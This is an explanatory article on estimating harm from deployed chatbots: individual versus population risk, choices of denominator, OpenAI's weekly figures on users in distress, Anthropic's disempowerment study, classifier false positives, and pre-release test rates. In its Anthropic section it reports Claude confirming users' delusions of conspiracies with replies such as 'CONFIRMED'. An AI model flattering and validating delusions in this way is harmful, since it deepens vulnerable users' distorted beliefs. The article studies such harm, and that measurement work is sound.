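# Individual Risk and Population Risk in Judging Harm from Deployed AI Models

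## Two ways to state the same risk

There are two standard ways to state how much harm an AI model does once it is deployed, meaning that people outside the laboratory use it. Individual risk is the probability that one person suffers a stated harm over a stated period or amount of use. Population risk, or expected cases, is the number of cases expected over a stated period among all the people exposed. For example, a user might swallow a dangerous dose of a medicine because a chatbot got the dose wrong. The chance of this may be tiny for any one user, but the yearly number of poisonings may still be large because the most popular chatbots have about a billion users each.

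Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have long used both individual risk and population risk. In *Guidance for Risk Characterization* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the questions that officials can answer with each. An official needs individual risk to find out who is at the highest risk or what risk the average person runs, and population risk to estimate how many cases to expect in a population over a given time. Any harm from a given source has both an individual risk and a population risk, and neither figure is more accurate than the other.

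### From one figure to the other

Population risk is the sum of the individual risks of everyone exposed. EPA remarks that adding them up person by person would take far more information than anyone normally has, so analysts multiply instead:

expected cases = number exposed × average individual risk

The expected number of cases depends heavily on how many people are exposed. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, imagine 200 million people who each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from some chemical. Multiplying the two numbers gives 200 expected cases. If only 2,000 people faced that risk, the expected number would be 0.002, although each person's risk would be the same. The period matters too. Rosenthal and colleagues take a lifetime as 70 years, so 200 cases over a lifetime is fewer than three a year.

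For practical purposes, one can read an expected count below 1 as a probability. In an example from EPA, 100 people each have a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. That makes 0.01 expected cases, or about a 1% chance that anyone in the group gets the cancer. EPA adds that for groups this small, individual risk is usually more meaningful to decision-makers.

The second factor in the identity is the average of everyone's risks, which can differ from the risk of the average user. In *Population Health Impacts*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) multiplies the average person's lifetime risk by the number of people, and assumes that harm is proportional to exposure. That assumption may be false for a chatbot. Suppose 90 people use one for an hour a day and 10 people use it for 11 hours, an average of two hours, and risk grows with the square of the hours. A two-hour user then has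 4 units of risk, while the group's average is 13 units. An analyst who multiplied the two-hour user's risk by 100 would miss more than two thirds of the cases.

Errors in the rate also carry over to the count. EPA says that most of its cancer rates are plausible upper bounds, so the number of cases calculated from them is an upper bound too. It warns against confusing that number with an actuary's prediction, which is based on a great deal of observed data.

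### Two models that rank in opposite orders

Two hypothetical models show how much individual risk and population risk can differ. In this example, both models can cause the same harm, the model causes every case, and all users of a model face the same risk.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Yearly risk per user | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected cases per year | 100 | 1 |
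| Chance of at least one case in a year | almost exactly 100% | about 63% |

B is 100 times more dangerous to each user, but A harms 100 times as many people because it has 10,000 times as many users. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose built a theory of prevention on this pattern, in which many people at small risk produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Someone choosing a chatbot who cares only about this harm should pick A. An official who can remove the harm from only one of the models, and wants to prevent as many cases as possible, should fix A. But if the official withdrew A from the market instead, and its billion users all moved to B and ran B's risk, the expected number of cases would rise from 100 a year to 10,000. The ranking by cases therefore partly reflects popularity, and neither ranking is enough to judge whether a model is acceptable without an acceptability criterion,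 a rule stating how much risk is tolerable.

The assumption of equal risk is the least realistic of the three. Suppose that all of A's risk falls on 1% of its users, perhaps people who are already unwell. Each of these 10 million people then has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 10 million and the expected count is still 100, but A now has a group of users who face the same risk as B's users, and that group is 100 times the size of B's entire user base. This is why risk analysts often report the maximum individual risk, which is the risk to the most exposed person, alongside the average. Rosenthal and colleagues note that this measure, unlike population risk, does not depend on how many people are exposed.

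The population risk figure depends on what counts as one source. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of 250 hazardous waste sites, each expected to cause only 0.8 cancer cases a year, but 200 cases a year together. A developer could likewise make Model A's population risk look small, knowingly or not, by reporting separately on each version, country or subscription plan.

### The chance of at least one case

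The last row of the table comes from a short calculation. Write p for each user's yearly risk and N for the number of users. One user gets through the year unharmed with probability 1 − p. If cases are independent, meaning that harm to one user makes harm to another neither more nor less likely, then all N users get through unharmed with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one case is whatever remains:

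1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The constant e is 2.718…. The approximation is close when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is then almost −p. For Model B, Np is 1, so the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63.2%. For Model A, Np is 100, and the chance of a year with no cases is e^(−100), about 4 in 10^44.

The approximation depends only on the product Np, which is the population risk. A model with a billion users and a yearly risk of one in a billion per user has the same 63% chance of at least one case as Model B, though the risk to each of its users is 10,000 times lower.

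This means that judging models by whether something bad has happened yet can be misleading. B will go a whole year without a case 37% of the time, and three years in a row about 5% of the time. A will have between 80 and 120 cases in nearly every year. A first year without a case is therefore weak evidence about B's risk, and we should expect regular cases from A even though it is the safer model to use.

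The formula fails when cases are not independent. Suppose A's entire risk came from a single software fault that would harm every user at once and had a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring in a given year. Each user's risk would still be 1 in 10 million, and the expected count would still be 100 cases a year. But the chance of at least one case would drop from near certainty to 1 in 10 million, and if the fault did occur, it would harm a billion people. In both situations, the expected count equals the individual risk multiplied by the number of users, so knowing only those two figures is not enough to distinguish the situations.

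### Prevalence, incidence, relative risk and absolute risk

Epidemiology supplies four more terms that matter once someone turns a count into a rate or compares two rates.

Prevalence is the share of people or conversations showing a condition during a given period. If 20 of 10,000 users show signs of a mental health crisis in their chats during one week, the weekly prevalence is 0.2%. OpenAI's weekly figures on users in distress measure prevalence.

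Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. If 50 of those 10,000 users enter a crisis for the first time within a year, the incidence is 5 per 1,000 users per year. The yearly risks of Models A and B are incidence figures.

Multiplying a weekly prevalence by 52 can greatly overstate the number of people affected in a year, because the same person may be counted in many weeks. If 20 users are in crisis every week, they might be the same 20 people all year, or 20 different people each week, for a total of 1,040. The weekly prevalence is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how long a crisis lasts or following individual users from week to week.

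Absolute risk is the probability of the harm, and relative risk is the ratio of two such probabilities. Rosenthal and colleagues start from a background cancer risk in the United States of one in four. A chemical that adds one in a million raises a person's risk from 0.25 to 0.250001. The absolute increase is 0.000001 and the relative risk is 1.000004, a change no one would notice in their own life. Across 200 million people, it still produces the 200 cases mentioned earlier. When a harm is rare, relative risk tends to make a small increase look large. If an update to Model A raised the yearly risk from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million, the relative risk would be 2, and a headline could truthfully report that the danger had doubled, although each user's absolute risk had risen by only 1 in 10 million.

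"B is 100 times more dangerous" is also a relative statement. The absolute difference in risk between the two models is just under 1 in 100,000 per user per year.

Some relative measures are calculated from counts. The National Academies' *Definitions of Selected Terms* defines the standardized incidence ratio as the number of observed cancer cases in a study population divided by the number expected in a standard population. A value above 1 means excess cases. A ratio of 1.2 could mean 12 cases where 10 were expected, or 12,000 where 10,000 were expected. Readers can't calculate the number of people harmed from the ratio without knowing the size of the population.

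### Who is at risk

So far the person at risk has been the user. That fits the medicine example and cases where a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, but not fraud. When someone has a model write scam messages, the user causes the harm, and the people who lose money are third parties who may never have used the model.

The identity still works here if it counts the people at risk rather than the users. Suppose 1 in 10 million of Model A's billion users runs such a scam in a given year, and each scammer cheats 50 people. Then 100 users cause harm and 5,000 third parties suffer it. Individual risk is the chance that someone the scammers might reach is cheated, and the number exposed is the number of people they might reach, which the model's developer may have no way of knowing. Dividing the 5,000 victims by A's billion users gives 1 in 200,000, which isn't anyone's individual risk because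 the users are not the ones in danger. The 1 in 10 million figure is a rate of misuse, not an individual risk.

### How many people the multiplier covers

The leading assistants now have about as many users as Model A's one billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as of late September. Two months earlier, the company had reported just over 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If the two counts use the same measure, the expected cases from a model with A's risk would have risen over the summer from about 100 a year to about 120, while the risk to each user stayed the same. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July and more than 1 billion by August 11, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026).

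These totals are rough, because ChatGPT's is weekly and Gemini's is monthly, and more people use a service in a month than in any one week. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites an analysis of web traffic from August 2025 that puts ChatGPT's monthly users at roughly 1.3 times its weekly users. At that ratio, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean nearly 1.6 billion monthly users. Calculating a yearly risk requires the number of people who use the service over a year, which is presumably higher still.

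The count can also be too high, because some people appear in it more than once. According to a footnote in OpenAI's own research, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), the company counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. An analyst who divides known cases by an inflated user count will understate individual risk, and multiplying a known risk per person by that count will overstate the number of cases.

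Users are one possible denominator, the unit of exposure that a count is divided by, and messages are another. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 about 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If Model A's users wrote at that pace, its 100 cases a year, or one per 10 million users, would come to one per 13 billion messages.

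## Counting harms in live use

The calculations so far took each model's rate of harm as given. For a real model, someone has to find the rate by counting cases of harm and dividing by the amount of use. People outside the AI companies can collect news reports of harm, but they rarely know how much the models are used. The companies know this, but they can mostly count only signs of trouble in the text of conversations, and these signs don't always mean that harm occurred.

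### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about AI failures and misuse. Members of the public and experts submit the reports, and reports of the same event become a single entry. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the number of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024.

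A harm enters the database only if a journalist covers it and someone submits the story. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. If journalists covered twice as large a share of cases this year as last year, the count would double even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Coverage is also likely to be uneven, because journalists may report a death after months of conversation with a chatbot but probably won't report the thousandth wrong dose of a medicine.

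The database is even less useful for comparing models. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton gives the example of scams on Facebook or Instagram, where reporters name the platform but not the tool the scammers used. Nobody can tell which model's count of harms should include those cases.

Researchers at MIT have built a tool that uses a language model to sort the incidents by type and severity. MIT warns that the sample is biased to some degree because reporting is voluntary, and that users should treat trends in the data as indicative only. For instance, the tool shows that fraud and scams made up a growing share of reported incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, but that share can rise simply because people report fewer incidents of other kinds. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination did fall in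 2025.

### What to divide by

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the missing denominator is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Santoro asks what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, people might be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or AI use might have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, but a count of harms alone is equally consistent with all of them.

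Growth in use has a large effect on harm counts for chatbots. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, a rise of about a third, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item citing Bloomberg.

Santoro thinks self-driving cars are the one area of AI where the problem is largely absent. Companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and the vehicles record how far they drive. Regulators can therefore calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies, places and years. Miles work well as a denominator because each one is an opportunity for a crash and they are easy to count.

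Opportunities for harm are much harder to define for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Santoro suggests counting the synthetic files, the people who see them or the settings in which a file could do damage, but nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, about 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

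Healthcare has better records, and Santoro finds three possible denominators there. The finest is the model inference, meaning each output an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. The next is the AI-assisted clinical decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The coarsest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active, however small its part.

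The choice of denominator can change the rate by orders of magnitude. Suppose that during an average hospital stay the AI systems generate 300 outputs and clinicians respond to six of them, and that one stay in 2,000 ends with an injury that follows an AI error. The same injuries then give a rate of 1 in 600,000 per output, 1 in 12,000 per decision and 1 in 2,000 per stay. A patient deciding whether to enter this hospital needs the rate per stay, because it is the only one of the three that is a risk to a person. An engineer who wants to know how often the software goes wrong would learn more from the rate per output.

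Santoro adds that none of these rates can establish whether the AI caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with patients treated without it. He encountered the problem while advising a project that borrows methods from disease surveillance. Its members, including researchers from MIT and the AI Incident Database, want to estimate the rate of harm and the scale of deployment for each type of incident, then classify each type as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic.

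### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

A chatbot's developer has several denominators in its logs. In October 2025, OpenAI used them in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* to estimate the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis, in three categories. The table below adds the number of people each share implies at the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then and at the 1.2 billion it has now.

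| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Journalists made the first of these conversions within days. Platformer, a technology newsletter, remarked that the percentages may look low but the absolute numbers are disturbingly large. Adding up the rows would overstate the total because, according to OpenAI, some users show signs in more than one category. The last column also assumes that the shares have not changed since 2025, but OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users' behavior changed.

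These figures are counts of people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. They include people who would have shown them without it, so the figures don't yet measure how much risk ChatGPT adds.

OpenAI also gave each category as a share of messages. For possible psychosis or mania, the share is 0.01%, or 1 message in 10,000, compared with about 1 user in 1,400. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported that ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, so 0.01% comes to about 250,000 messages a day. A company that wanted to reassure the public could quote 1 in 10,000 messages, while a critic could quote 560,000 people a week from the same research.

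We can check the share of users against the share of messages if we know how many messages people send. Chatterji and colleagues' figures imply about 26 messages per user per week, so 10,000 users send about 260,000 messages, of which 0.01% is 26. Seven of the 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, so they would send between three and four such messages each. The result is rough, since a share that rounds to 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which puts the answer between about two and six. But it suggests that the typical user OpenAI counts in this category sends a handful of such messages in a week, rather than writing about nothing else.

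The same check fails for suicide because the two shares use different definitions. The user share, 0.15%, counts people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message share, 0.05%, counts messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation (thinking about suicide) or intent. The message definition is broader, partly because many people think about suicide without planning it, so some of those messages presumably come from people outside the 0.15%. Dividing one figure by the other would give nearly nine messages per person, but that isn't a valid average for the 0.15%.

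The unit of counting also affects which cases a classifier can find. In a later post on recognizing risk in context, OpenAI wrote that warning signs can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss a person whose messages are worrying only when read together.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a benchmark, described in its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), that tests the quality of a model's replies but doesn't measure how many users are in distress. Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that by October the company had also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. OpenAI cautioned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, so anyone comparing a newer prevalence figure with those from 2025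 will need to check the definitions first.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's shares are weekly prevalences. The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 0.07% to about 3.6%, depending on how many people appear in more than one week. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If each week brings entirely new people, it is 52 × 0.07%, or 3.64%. If each week's people are drawn at random, a few are picked more than once, and the yearly share is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)^52, or 3.58%.

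Most plausible cases lie between those ends. Suppose that a person's signs show up for D weeks in a row and that nobody has two episodes in the same year. The first week contributes the whole weekly share. Each of the 51 weeks after it adds only the newcomers, who are 1/D of that week's cases:

yearly share = weekly share × (1 + 51/D)

| How long signs last in each person | Share of users over a year | People, out of 1.2 billion |
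|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.64% | 43.7 million |
| 4 weeks | 0.96% | 11.6 million |
| 13 weeks | 0.34% | 4.1 million |
| All year | 0.07% | 840,000 |

The relevant duration is how long the signs appear in conversations with ChatGPT. A manic episode lasts at least a week by the usual psychiatric definition and can last for months, which points to the middle rows, but someone who is unwell for three months may mention it in only one of those months.

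The table also assumes that the same 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Some people use it daily and others a few times a year, and any single week's users include most of the daily users but few of the occasional ones. Heavier users therefore count for more in a weekly share than in a yearly one.

OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing a four-week share alongside the weekly one. A four-week share of 0.28% would mean new people each week, while a share still at 0.07% would mean the same people were returning. Until then, comparing the 0.07% with surveys of the general population is risky, because those surveys commonly cover the past year or a whole lifetime.

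### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used conversations as its denominator. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers and two academic co-authors, looks for disempowerment. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

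A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated each of the three separately. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs, which they call reality distortion, as mild if the model failed to correct a minor factual error and as severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In one group of severe conversations, users described elaborate plots against them by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

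The data were 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no chance of being relevant, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.
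2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group so that the researchers could study the patterns without reading private conversations.

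Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations (roughly 1 in 1,300). According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300.

The researchers also looked for actualized distortion, their term for cases where the conversation contains evidence that the potential distortion became real. A user might say that Claude had opened their eyes and then report confronting a supposed conspirator, or might regret sending a message that Claude wrote. The researchers found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential showed signs of actual distortion. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076%, the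 rate of severe potential, does not give the share of severe cases that ended badly, because the researchers also checked moderate cases for actualization, and those are about five times as common.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who later regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the classifier may also have counted some conversations in which nothing like this happened.

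The researchers calculated that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The 100 million is an assumption, not a count of Claude's traffic. They call it conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. Applying Claude's rate to another product is a further assumption. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where less than 1% had disempowerment potential at the moderate level or above, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot whose users write less code would presumably have a higher rate, even if its replies were no worse.

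The result is also a count of conversations, not people. In one day, 76,000 such conversations would involve 76,000 people if each affected user had one, or 19,000 if each had four. Anthropic's study did not track users across conversations, so it gives neither an individual risk nor a number of people harmed.

### False positives when cases are rare

Both companies relied on automated classifiers, which can miss real cases and flag conversations that are not cases. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. When cases are very rare, false positives can outnumber real cases in the count even if specificity is only slightly below 100%.

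If 0.05% of a million conversations are real cases, there are 500 cases and 999,500 other conversations. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 400 of the cases. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000. In total it flags about 1,400 conversations, or 0.14%. Although it classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly, only 29% of its flags are right. An analyst who reported the 0.14% as the prevalence would overstate it almost threefold.

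The result depends mostly on specificity, as the same example shows with other values:

| Specificity | False flags per million conversations | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,995 | 1.04% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.14% | 29% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.05% | 80% |

In the last row, the flagged share matches the true prevalence only because the classifier's errors happen to cancel out. It misses 100 real cases and wrongly flags 100 other conversations, which make up a fifth of its flags.

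False flags distort yearly figures even more. A person in crisis may appear in the data for several weeks running, but random errors fall mostly on new people each week. If a classifier checked every user once a week with a specificity of 99.9%, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of unaffected users at least once in a year. A count of everyone flagged during the year would then consist mostly of people flagged by mistake.

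### Correcting the count

An analyst who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged share to the true prevalence. The standard method comes from the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now apply it to AI models that grade text. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the flagged share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

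flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0004 ÷ 0.799, which gives the true 0.05%.

Nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the usual approach, which is to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of items that humans have also labeled. For rare harms, the calibration set has to be very large. If the analyst in the example assumed a specificity of 99.95% instead of the true 99.9%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.11%, more than double the true value. At an assumed 99.85%, it would be negative.

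Even 10,000 hand-labeled non-cases would leave a lot of doubt about the prevalence. If the true specificity is 99.9%, we would expect about 10 false flags among them. If we observe 10, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 5 to 18 per 10,000. With those limits, the formula gives a prevalence between zero and about 0.11%.

A negative estimate means that false flags alone could explain everything the classifier found. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below 1 minus the specificity. Its classifier had a specificity of 96.8% on a calibration set of 164 pairs, so the cutoff was 3.2%. That is acceptable when a large share of the items are positive, but the same classifier would be useless for measuring a harm that occurs in one conversation in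 2,000.

An easier way to deal with false positives is to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. In the example, reviewers who read 300 of the 1,400 flagged conversations would find that about 29% were flagged correctly. Multiplying the flagged share by 29% gives the share of all conversations that are correctly flagged cases, 0.04%. Dividing that by the sensitivity gives the estimated share that are cases, whether flagged or not, 0.05%. The analyst still needs to know the sensitivity, which is hard to estimate because the missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations.

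Low sensitivity biases the count downward. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored automated transaction agents in live use and caught only about 20% of the defect patterns. In an illustration with sensitivities between 18% and 22%, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the sensitivity and the assumed specificity. The paper presents this range only as an order of magnitude. In one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, and no formula can recover a true rate from zero. When a classifier finds almost nothing, the result is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the classifier's sensitivity is known.

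A comparison between two models can also be reversed if the judge makes different errors on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested using a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the results for another model. On a set of biology questions, the judges were much better at grading one model than the other, and in one case the correction led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The same could happen when a company compares harm rates before and after an update. If the new model writes in a different style, the classifier may make different mistakes on it, and part of any change in the flagged share will come from the classifier.

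### What the companies disclosed about error

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, explaining that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it did not say whether it had corrected its estimates, and it gave no sensitivity, specificity or share of correct flags. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. If the 0.07% is a raw flagged share, a specificity of 99.93% per user would be enough to produce it with no real cases. With so many users, some cases are surely real, but the published figures are not enough to estimate how many.

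OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable. This figure does not measure their agreement on whether the user was in crisis.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with those of a human who rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in all. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The conversations came from users who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. This is a sensible way to test whether the model applies the scales as a human would, since a random sample of 50 would probably contain no severe cases. However, it gives little information about how often the model wrongly rates ordinary conversations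 as severe.

A small error rate in Opus's ratings could account for most of the reported severe cases. The reported 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, all from the 110,233 that passed the first stage. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of those 110,233 as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole count. In the validation sample, 13 of the 350 ratings (almost 4%) were off by two levels or more, although some of those may have been too low, and ordinary conversations are probably easier to rate. Errors of one level could also inflate the count. Moderate reality distortion potential occurs in about 1 conversation in 245, so if Opus rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, they would make up over half of the reported severe cases.

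The validation for actualized distortion was even more limited. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until its answers matched their own judgments on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they searched the larger dataset for those examples. This is reasonable evidence against a large error, but it doesn't show how often the classifier was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% rate, 0.045% to 0.052%, reflects only random variation in which conversations were sampled, so it would be just as narrow if half the detections were wrong.

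To estimate how many cases the first-stage model missed, Anthropic ran both it and the full classifier on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The first stage discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated as moderate or severe for any kind of distortion. If it discards severe reality distortion at the same rate, the 0.076% should be about 0.086%, and the hypothetical 76,000 conversations a day should be about 86,000. But the first stage discarded 78% of the feedback conversations and 93% of the random sample, so the 12% may not apply to ordinary traffic.

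## Forecasting harm rates before release

Developers test a model before release to identify its harms without waiting for live use. The tests usually produce a failure rate, the share of test prompts that get an unacceptable reply. This rate is neither an individual risk nor a population risk, because testers choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail.

### What a failure rate on a test means

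OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations in which the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The August 2025 version broke OpenAI's rules in 72.7% of its replies, and the October version in 7.4%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The figures show that the newer version handled these hard cases much better, but they don't measure the share of users in crisis whom ChatGPT failed.

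A later paper from OpenAI makes it possible to compare such tests with live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report both rates for several versions of GPT-5:

| Kind of unacceptable reply | Model | Failures on hard prompts | Rate in live use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
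| Sexual content | GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The test failure rate for hate is about 400 times the live rate. The gap matters mainly because test and live rates often don't rise and fall together. In the test, GPT-5.1 failed more often on hate than on sexual content, but in live use it failed less often on hate. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test failure rate for sexual content fell by two fifths while the live rate rose by two thirds. GPT-5.4 had a test failure rate of 0.0% on help with non-violent crime, but it gave such help in about one in 9,000 live replies.

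### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

One remedy is to multiply each failure rate by the share of real messages that make that kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose this after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, 79% of which reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. Their formula is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages

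They take the shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, are:

| Kind of request | Requests not refused in the test | Requests per million messages | Harmful replies per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |
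| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

The failure rate for sexual content is 9 times the one for self-harm, but the estimated frequency is about 1,000 times as high. The estimated frequency is closer to a population risk than the failure rate is, although it still counts a reply about self-harm and a sexual reply as equally harmful. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are as hard as the average real request of their kind. If they are harder, the last column is too high. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and don't claim precision.

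The potential for harm also depends on how many people use a model. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%. After weighting by reach and severity, they put the potential burden of harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. They add that this burden is not an estimate of how many teenagers come to harm.

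### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a developer replaces the hard prompts with a fair sample of real messages and finds no failures at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. As with users who get through a year unharmed, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is now the failure rate. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

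(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 3 in 1,000. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

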